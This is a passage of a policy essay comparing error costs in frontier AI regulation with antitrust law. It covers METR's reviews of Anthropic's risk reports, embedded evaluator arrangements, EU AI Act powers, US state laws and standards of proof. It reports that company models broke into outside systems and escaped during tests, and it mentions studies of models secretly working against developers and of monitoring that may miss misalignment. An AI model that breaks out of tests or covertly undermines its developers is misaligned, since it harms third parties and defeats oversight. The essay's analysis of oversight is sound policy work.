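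METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but did not accept that Anthropic had demonstrated it. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A regulator can learn almost nothing about the actual risk from a method that would report "low" in either case.

Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led METR's reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator with only the public evidence would have trusted the monitoring too much, which makes a false negative more likely.

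Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight and say it rests solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could have repeated any error in that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

In a second review, on a different risk, METR found a similar gap between the public and private evidence. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said a higher figure seemed plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section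 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In both cases the private evidence was more worrying than the public version, though two cases from one company are too few to establish a pattern. METR could find the difference only because Anthropic let it read the private version. If companies expect a restriction every time they share such evidence, they may stop sharing it.

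### What outsiders may see and publish

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced new terms for independent evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has begun giving a six-person METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic gave up its veto over the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publication rights. The company says it can't publish everything itself because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

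Three weeks later, METR published a study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Few outsiders had ever seen so much of a frontier developer's work. METR staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed employees about fifteen times and examined internal data. They estimated that the models' capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

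Readers could not check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say which findings depended on them. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about it.

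OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with four organizations, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined task. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.

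The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which allow OpenAI to redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. This restriction may prevent false alarms based on rumours, but it also makes it harder to use information from the people most likely to know about a problem.

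In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay is sensible when a report would show hackers how to break in, but a regulator that learns of a fault from the published report may do so only after the best time to intervene has passed.

Several safety researchers think OpenAI's safety programme falls far short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Other critics doubt that any such arrangement can work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points out that METR has only about 35 employees, takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, and has social ties to their staff. Amodei had compared embedded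 evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that a bank can't send its supervisors away, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

METR's published criticism of Anthropic suggests that it has not simply protected the company, although METR notes that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. Outside reviewers can also overstate risk, since people who choose to spend their careers looking for dangerous AI may be quicker than others to see danger in an ambiguous transcript.

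Competition authorities handle confidentiality by reading trade secrets themselves and removing them from published decisions. An AI regulator with the same power could see everything Anthropic redacted without revealing it to competitors. It would still need staff who could judge the material, and outside scientists could not check the staff's work.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of whether humans could lose control of AI is too young for anyone's judgment to deserve much trust. Companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She wants outsiders to spend less effort auditing those claims and more producing new evidence, and to publish as much of it as possible so that others can dispute their conclusions.

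### The evidence dilemma

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (February 2026), which Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts wrote for governments, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

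Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang and other scientists called in 2024 for AI policy to rest on a scientific understanding of the risks. The history of AI gives some reason for caution about early alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared misuse. It released the full model that November, after it saw no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was far weaker than the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people now use, and a law based on the fears of 2019 would have restricted a harmless product.

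*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues, however, that a high standard of evidence can lead governments to systematically neglect some risks. Tobacco companies spent years calling for more research while people died of smoking. AI companies could delay regulation in a similar way, since they decide which tests to run and which results to publish. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, so a government that acts only on firm evidence will tend to address those first, even if other harms are more serious.

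The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Bommasani and his colleagues also want governments to make companies more transparent and to detect risks earlier, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* treats evidence as indispensable. The two sides disagree mainly about what a government should do while evidence is lacking. Waiting is prudent if it will produce the missing evidence before the harm becomes serious. It usually will for faults that customers notice, but it is much less likely to for hidden misalignment, because METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and another six months of results from the same methods would not resolve that doubt. In that case, a regulator that demands firm evidence before acting would in effect allow the release.

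Demanding firm proof of safety would lead to false positives, because even a careful developer can't yet show that its model is free of misalignment.

Better evidence reduces both false positives and false negatives, and a regulator can get some of it. Much as an antitrust official reads contracts, a regulator can inspect a developer's security, count how many of its systems are monitored and check whether it ran the tests it promised. The regulator could use this evidence to order a specific fix without first determining whether the model has hidden aims.

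## Which errors do current AI laws in the EU and the US guard against?

The European Commission can now compel AI developers to hand over the kind of evidence that METR and other outside reviewers see only with a company's permission. It can also order a model off the EU market, but as of early December 2026 it had publicly used these powers only to ask questions. American state laws give officials much weaker powers, yet the US government forced a frontier model offline in June.

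### What the EU AI Act allows

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024. Its strictest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Developers must test these models, including by attacking their safeguards, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Following a code of practice is one way to show compliance. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*), but not Meta.

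These duties took effect in August 2025. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. In the official text, the European Commission's *Article 90* covers alerts, *Article 91* covers information, *Article 92* covers evaluations, and *Article 93* covers orders against a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds interim measures.

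| Step | What must be true first | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | An independent scientific panel has "reason to suspect" a concrete risk | The AI Office considers investigating |
| Information (Article 91) | The Commission needs it to check compliance | The developer must supply documents and answers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk | The AI Office or outside experts test the model |
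| Safeguards (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk | The developer must reduce the risk |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | The model partly or wholly leaves the EU market |
| Interim measure (2026 regulation) | There is an urgent risk of serious damage, and the developer appears to have broken the Act | The Commission can block a release before it opens formal proceedings |

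The Commission generally needs more evidence for more severe measures, as the threshold arithmetic suggests it should. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, even if almost half of the experts see no danger. That is a reasonable standard for a step that only prompts officials to look into the matter.

Article 93 requires a "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission can demand safeguards, but it sets no such condition for the most severe measures, such as withdrawing a model. EU courts would probably still want strong evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. Developers also have a right to be heard, which a recital borrows from EU product law (Springlex, 2024). That law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond, so the ordinary procedure would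 finish too late if a developer planned to release a dangerous model in a week.

An interim measure could be fast enough. It needs only a prima facie finding (one based on a first look at the evidence) that the developer broke the Act. The rule closely resembles the one for interim measures in EU competition law, but it does not mention that the risk must be of irreparable as well as serious damage. This omission makes false negatives less likely and false positives more likely.

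Even if a model is dangerous, the Commission must still find a breach. It often could, because failing to reduce a systemic risk is a breach. But the finding would be hard to support if the developer had been careful and nobody had foreseen the danger.

A developer might also dispute whether the Commission has this power. The regulation cites the Act's provisions on evaluations and fines as its basis, and neither is mainly about emergency orders. In the *Microsoft* case, the EU court struck down the monitoring trustee because the Commission had no power to create one. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, so the regulation only lets it act sooner.

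The same regulation addresses a weakness of outside testing, the developer's control over what testers see. The Commission can demand a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and all the access that employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the testers do. Better access should reduce both false positives and false negatives, if the AI Office has people who can use it.

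Under Article 93, the Commission makes "requests", but it can fine a developer that ignores one. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). A developer can also end a case by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Christoph compares this to how companies settle EU competition cases.

### What the Commission has done so far

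The EU amended the Act in July 2026, just before enforcement began. The amendments delayed many duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, until 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But the Commission kept its powers over general-purpose models, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns against reading the amendments as a general pause. The EU thus accepted more false negatives for ordinary uses of AI, where the harm is usually easier to repair, but kept its powers against catastrophic harm.

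The European Commission calls informal talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

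By October the AI Office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organizations' systems. It had found the companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient, according to Euronews reporting summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

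Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and might open them that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced any evaluation, restriction or fine under its new powers.

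Legal experts also doubt that the Act applies to the incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. Stanciuc reports that the Act might still apply if the incidents are treated as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. If the exemption does cover them, the Act does not reach the tests in which some of the best evidence of danger now appears. A regulator that could act only after release would have to wait until the public was exposed.

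The AI Office also has few staff to use its powers. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, Pour Demain and other groups pointed out that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. Without that capacity, the AI Office is likely to miss developers that report selectively.

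### What happened to the power to stop a release in US states

In August 2024, California's legislature passed a much stronger bill than the law the state has now. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable a catastrophe, such as mass casualties. The bill did not require a licence, but the attorney general could have asked a court for an order enforcing the ban. Legislators had already dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred.

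Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, and his veto message raised both kinds of error. He warned that the bill could create a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even when no one used the model in a risky setting. He agreed with the bill's author that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

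The second reason is the better argument for a veto. Newsom's first objection was that the bill missed small models, but it would still have caught some large ones, which is more than having no law would do. That objection therefore supports a veto only if the bill would have led people to neglect other precautions, or legislators to stop looking for a better law. Newsom also had an economic reason to worry about false positives, since by his count 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

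Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which developers would disclose more and report harmful incidents, and the state would protect whistleblowers and encourage outside evaluation. They took no position on any bill. They favoured policies that would produce more evidence, because experts disagree about how likely the severe harms are.

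SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, followed much of this advice. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and explain how it applied the framework to each new frontier model. It must also send the state summaries of how it assessed the risks from using its models internally, a use that the EU's research exemption may cover. Any frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not ban dangerous releases.

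New York's RAISE Act was weakened in a similar way. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade developers to deploy a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it. The March 2026 amendments removed the ban, reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and aligned most of the text with California's law. Under the amended act, developers must report incidents within 72 hours.

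Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same basic design but requires an independent audit every year. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York had dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiations in which industry had a strong influence. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York.

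The auditors will check whether a developer follows its own framework. Suppose one developer promises a month of testing but releases a safe model after three weeks, while another promises three days, keeps its promise and releases a dangerous model. The first has broken the law and the second may not have, so the attorney general could punish the more careful developer. A developer that expects this may promise less. But the first developer's loss would be small, because a fine does not take a useful model off the market.

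The penalties may also be too small to deter a large company. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the strictest state duties, and 0.002% for one with $50 billion. The EU's maximum would be 3% for both. However, a company with several violations could owe an American state more than one penalty.

US courts may limit state laws further. Curl and Rozenshtein note that federal judges have blocked election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because their broad wording could discourage satire and parody. Developers might similarly argue that a duty to publish safety plans violates their right to free speech. Such a challenge would guard against false positives that have little to do with whether the developer is safe.

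### Federal policy

The federal government has tried to block state AI laws more often than it has tried to write its own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Illinois passed an AI law about seven months later.

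Supporters of a single national rule argue mainly from decision costs, saying that fifty different laws would cost companies too much to follow. For frontier safety, this argument is fairly weak so far. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three state laws share a core template, so a developer can reuse much of the same work. Removing these laws without a federal replacement would save some compliance work but leave nobody to receive the incident reports.

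Federal testing remains voluntary. The export-control law behind the Fable 5 order let officials act without first convincing a judge that the model was dangerous, though it was not written for judging whether a model is safe enough for the public.

The Federal Trade Commission has meanwhile begun to use its consumer protection powers, which cover deceptive and unfair business practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had demanded documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. These powers apply more readily to a company that misled its customers about a product's safety than to one whose customers were satisfied but whose model harmed somebody else. The probe also has decision costs. According to Axios, Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how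 it designs its models.

Some members of Congress want much stronger laws. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development.

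The Sanders and Casar bill would allow many false positives to avoid one catastrophic false negative. The number of false positives would depend largely on the list of precursor traits, because a harmless system could have one of them. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the ban would criminalize AI that people already use. Neither bill has become law.

### How legal thresholds create both errors

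Most of these laws first sort models by the computing power used to train them. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. The three states use 10²⁶ and reserve their strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado argues that these definitions have no strong technical basis.

Two well-known models show how the EU's threshold can go wrong. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is

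operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers the model uses for each token, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model on one that uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, and the later training added little.

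Llama 3.1 is therefore above the EU threshold and R1 is below it, although R1 did much better on difficult mathematics and coding tests. Llama 3.1 is now far behind the frontier, and it has been downloadable for more than two years without any known catastrophe. If the law is meant to cover the most capable models, it wrongly includes Llama 3.1 today and wrongly excluded R1 in January 2025. This comparison shows that computing power was a poor guide to what R1 could do, but it doesn't show that R1 was dangerous.

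The EU can correct such mistakes one model at a time. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not belong in the category, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can also change the threshold. According to Maldonado, California's law requires only a yearly reassessment, so errors there may last until the legislature acts.

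The American threshold will cover more models as computing gets cheaper. No model on the market had crossed it when the Biden administration first used it in 2023, and Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will be above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But developers can copy much of a large model's ability into a smaller one through distillation. New York's original bill covered distilled models, but the amended law does not.

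Revenue is an even less direct sign of danger. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product to sell. Such a company could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and still avoid the strictest state duties. A small laboratory owned by a large retailer might have to meet them, because the states count affiliates' revenue.

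Crossing a threshold does not stop a release, which limits the harm these errors do. A harmless developer caught by SB 53 has to write and publish documents, a modest cost for a company with $500 million in revenue. Thresholds are also easy to apply, and developers can work out before training whether they will cross one. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary. It is more harmful to miss a dangerous developer, because the state may then receive no framework or risk assessment from that developer.

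### Does the antitrust contrast reappear?

On paper, the contrast between EU and US antitrust largely carries over to AI law. Under the EU's AI rules, as under Article 102, the European Commission can investigate a company, decide the case and impose the fine. In the American states, an attorney general has to go to court, the penalties are small and nobody has a specific power to stop a release. Legislators in California and New York voted to ban dangerous releases, but the governors kept either ban from taking effect.

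But the state laws are stricter than American antitrust in one respect. Section 2 applies only once a firm has done something unlawful, whereas SB 53 makes every large frontier developer disclose its plans, whether or not anyone suspects it of wrongdoing. This disclosure reduces false negatives and places a fairly small burden on safe developers.

In practice, the contrast has so far been reversed. The US government acted three days after Fable 5's release, on disputed evidence, while the Commission was still asking questions months after the summer's incidents. The comparison is partly unfair, because the Commission had no enforcement powers in June and a single American order does not establish a pattern. Still, the order shows that American caution in antitrust depends heavily on courts. Officials could act here without first persuading a judge, so that protection against false positives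 was missing.

These differences may reflect where developers are based as well as error costs. Most frontier developers are American, so a mistaken EU order would mainly hurt foreign shareholders, although European customers would also lose the product. The 2026 amendments fit this explanation. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The EU then delayed the duties that burden many European businesses and kept those that fall mostly on American developers.

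Where developers are based explains less in the United States. California was the first of the three states to regulate frontier AI, though it should have been the last if governments simply protected local companies. But Newsom's veto and the weaker law that followed suggest that the industry's presence affected how strict the rules became.

Foreign pressure may also explain why the Commission has moved slowly. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. An EU official who fears a trade dispute may delay an order for reasons unrelated to the chance that a model is dangerous.

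The Commission's treatment of Mistral, a French developer that signed the same code of practice, would help to tell these explanations apart. If the Commission restricted an American model but not a Mistral model when the evidence about both was equally worrying, industrial policy would explain the difference better than any view about which error is worse.

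## Who should have to prove what, and which measures can be undone?

Legislators can favour different errors in different parts of a legal system. They can require strong evidence before a regulator halts a model and much weaker evidence before it asks for documents. They can do this by adjusting the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence does not settle the matter, and the standard of proof, which is how probable a claim must be before a decision-maker may act on it.

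Suppose the evidence suggests a 10% probability that a release is dangerous. The release goes ahead whether the regulator has to show that it is more likely than not to be dangerous or the developer has to show that it is more likely than not to be safe. Shifting the burden of proof to the developer changes the result only if the developer must also meet a higher standard, such as a 99% probability of safety.

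The burden of proof also affects what evidence developers produce. A developer can protect itself by running few tests if the regulator must prove danger. Requiring the developer to prove safety gives it a reason to test the model and disclose the results, but also to choose tests the model will pass.

### Should antitrust plaintiffs have to prove more?

In ordinary American civil cases, including antitrust cases, the plaintiff has to prove its claim by a "preponderance of the evidence", which usually means more likely than not. *The Easterbrook Theorem* concludes that this standard is too low for antitrust if false positives cost more than false negatives. The model resembles Kaivanto's, with a court that condemns a firm if the evidence is above some cutoff. The expected cost of errors is

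α × φₚ × cₚ + β × φₐ × cₐ

where α is the share of harmless firms that the court condemns and β is the share of harmful firms that it excuses. The proportions of harmless and harmful firms among the defendants are φₚ and φₐ, and the costs of a false positive and a false negative are cₚ and cₐ. The total is lowest when evidence at the cutoff is

(φₚ × cₚ) / (φₐ × cₐ)

times as likely to come from a harmful firm as from a harmless one.

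Scholars disagree about what "more likely than not" means. Some think the evidence only has to be more typical of harmful firms than of harmless ones, which requires a likelihood ratio above 1. Others also consider the base rate and ask whether this particular firm is probably harmful, which requires a ratio above φₚ/φₐ. Wright and Mungan prove that the best cutoff is stricter than either if at least half of the defendants are harmless and false positives do more harm than false negatives. For example, if a false positive does twice as much harm as a false negative, the court should be at least two-thirds sure before condemning a firm.

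The same mathematics also shows that waiting until harm is more likely than not can cause too many false negatives. In the invented example, where 5% of AI models were dangerous and a false negative was nine times as harmful as a false positive, the best threshold was a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. That is stricter than the threshold that ignores the base rate, but much more lenient than the ratio of 19 needed to show that harm is more likely than not.

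The theorem therefore supports a high standard of proof only if one already accepts Easterbrook's ranking of which errors do more harm. Wright and Mungan accept it for antitrust, though they concede that it is controversial and that direct evidence is scarce. They also assume that the standard does not affect how many firms behave harmfully, but a higher standard may encourage harmful conduct and a lower one may discourage useful conduct. They examined those effects in separate work.

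American courts have also made it easier to end weak antitrust cases early. In 1986 the Supreme Court tightened the test that a plaintiff must pass to reach trial. But by that stage the parties have usually paid for an expensive exchange of documents, so in 2007 the Court told judges to reject complaints that allege too few facts before the exchange begins. This reduces decision costs, but a plaintiff with a good case may lose because the proof is in the defendant's files. The same rule would be especially damaging for AI safety, since developers hold most of the evidence.

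### Temporary orders

A judge may have to decide whether to stop something before hearing all the evidence. In June 1985 Hospital Products, a small manufacturer of surgical staplers, told dealers that American Hospital Supply was no longer its distributor. The distributor sued for breach of contract and won a preliminary injunction, a court order that kept the contract in force until the trial. Upholding the order for a divided appeals court, Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, wrote that a judge should grant an injunction only if

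P × Hₚ > (1 − P) × H_d

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hₚ is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and H_d is the harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. A plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning should get the injunction if refusing it would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as granting it. This is the threshold formula applied to a temporary order. It allows a judge to act on evidence that would be too weak to win the trial.

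The formula counts only irreparable harm, meaning harm that damages awarded after the trial would not make good. The distributor held unsold staplers worth an estimated $10 million to almost $30 million, and it probably could not have collected full damages because the manufacturer, Hospital Products, was insolvent. The manufacturer had some protection because the distributor had posted a $5 million bond to compensate it if the injunction turned out to be a mistake.

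An AI developer that could not pay for a catastrophe is in a similar position to the insolvent manufacturer, which strengthens the case for acting in advance. A government could promise to compensate developers for mistaken pauses, although federal court rules do not require it to post a bond. Compensation would shift much of the loss to taxpayers and make developers less wary of investing, but customers would still have to wait for the model.

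The dissenting judge complained that the majority never put numbers into its formula, and feared that the injunction had helped to destroy a company that no bond could replace. Posner had presented the formula as a summary of the questions judges already asked, and accepted that they usually could not quantify the answers. A court also could not use the formula to stop a dangerous AI release that broke no law, because P is the probability that the plaintiff is legally in the right.

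In EU competition law, the Commission can impose interim measures if a firm appears at first sight to have broken the law and there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* describes the standard of proof as fairly high, even though the Commission does not yet have to establish an infringement. Unlike the American test, the EU test does not explicitly weigh the harm to competition against the harm the order would do to the firm, although EU law requires the order to be proportionate.

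On 15 October 2025 Meta banned rival AI assistants from the software that connects businesses to WhatsApp, which left Meta AI as the only general-purpose assistant on the service. In March 2026 it let rivals return for a fee. The Commission thought the fee had the same effect as the ban, and on 9 June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) explains that without the order, smaller companies might lose their chance to challenge the large ones while the market was still developing.

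The Commission's order against Meta was only its second imposing interim measures under the current rules, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* notes that national authorities use interim measures more often, particularly in France. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Ordered by EU to Halt WhatsApp Curbs on AI Rivals* (2026) reported that Meta vowed to appeal.

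If the order is a mistake, Meta can reintroduce its fee later, but rivals may keep the users they won in the meantime. The order lasts until the Commission reaches a final decision, which has no legal deadline. The Commission issued the order about six months after opening the investigation, which would be too slow to stop an AI release planned for the following week.

### When can a regulator undo a pause?

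Officials can lift an order to delay a release, but that does not give back the lost time. Suppose a model would be useful for six months before a better one replaced it. If the replacement still arrives on schedule, a one-month pause removes a sixth of the model's useful life. A developer three months ahead of its rivals could still lead after such a pause, but one two weeks ahead would lose its lead and might also lose customers who sign long contracts elsewhere.

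In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball writes that every month matters in the competition with China, and worries that one bad court ruling could delay American developers by much more than a month. This is a stronger argument against halting research than against delaying one release, because a developer can keep working on its next model while it waits. Still, an order delaying every American release would do more damage than an order delaying just one.

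The case for a pause also depends on how easily a regulator could undo the release. It is strongest just before a developer publishes a model's files, because nobody can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. If the developer will keep control of the model, the regulator has to consider whether anyone would notice harm early enough to withdraw the model.

A temporary order also needs a rule for what happens if the evidence is still unclear when its term ends. If the order expires unless the regulator proves danger, the developer can release the model while the doubt remains. If the order continues until the developer proves safety, a one-month pause could last several years, because nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is free of misalignment.

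One compromise is to allow a short first pause on weak evidence and require stronger evidence for each extension, because a mistaken pause does more harm as rivals catch up. But this gives the developer a reason to cooperate slowly with investigators, so a legislature might let the regulator extend the pause if the developer withholds information.

A regulator can allow a small trial in a regulatory sandbox instead of pausing a release, but it will learn little about rare harms. If none of 10,000 users comes to harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the 95% confidence level, or 30,000 people among 100 million users. Criminals are unlikely to volunteer for a supervised trial, so the regulator would also learn little about deliberate misuse.

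### Weighing the size of the harm

Under the usual standard for blocking a merger, an authority asks whether harm to competition is more likely than not. In 2019 a panel led by the economist Jason Furman advised the British government to let its competition authority also consider the size of the possible harm. The panel was thinking of cases like Facebook's purchase of Instagram for $1 billion in 2012. Instagram may then have had less than an even chance of becoming a serious rival to Facebook, but if it would have become one on its own, the purchase could have harmed consumers a great deal.

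The panel called its proposal a "balance of harms" test, which Frontier Economics' *Rebalancing the scales* illustrates with two mergers. One has a 60% chance of costing consumers €10, an expected loss of €6. The other has a 10% chance of costing them €100, an expected loss of €10. The usual standard would block only the first merger, although the second has the larger expected loss. Blocking both would be right only if their expected benefits were smaller than these losses.

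The Furman panel expected its balance-of-harms test to let authorities block more mergers. *The balance of probabilities vs. the balance of harms in merger control* (Spiegel, 2025) shows that the test could also allow mergers that the usual standard would block. The usual standard depends on whether the median outcome is harmful, while the balance of harms depends on the average outcome. If a merger has a 60% chance of costing consumers €10 million and a 40% chance of saving them €50 million, harm is more likely than not, so the usual standard would block it. But consumers would gain €14 million on average, so the balance-of-harms test would allow it.

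In Spiegel's examples, the new test is stricter when the authority is unsure how strong a competitor the target would have become, and more lenient when it is unsure how much the merger will reduce costs. He warns that these results may depend on his other assumptions.

Another objection concerns the panel's evidence that past enforcement had been too weak. No authority had blocked any of the more than 400 acquisitions that the five largest technology companies had made in a decade, and the panel inferred that some harmful ones had probably gone through. Truth on the Market's *The Furman Report is a Flimsy Basis for a New UK Competition Policy* (2020) called this very poor reasoning, because even a well-run system misses some harmful cases in order to avoid condemning harmless ones. The objection is correct, but it weakens the claim that past enforcement was too lenient more than it weakens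 the test, which counts both kinds of error.

The test's main practical drawback is that the authority must estimate the size of harms and benefits that may be years away. The British government preferred a simpler change. In 2021 it was planning to let the authority block mergers by the most powerful digital firms if there was a "realistic prospect" of substantial harm to competition, according to Oxera's *Assessment of proposals for an SMS merger regime in the UK* (2021). That would have lowered the probability of harm needed to block a merger, without requiring the authority to compare the sizes of the harm and the benefit. But Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* still gives the balance of probabilities as the test for in-depth reviews.

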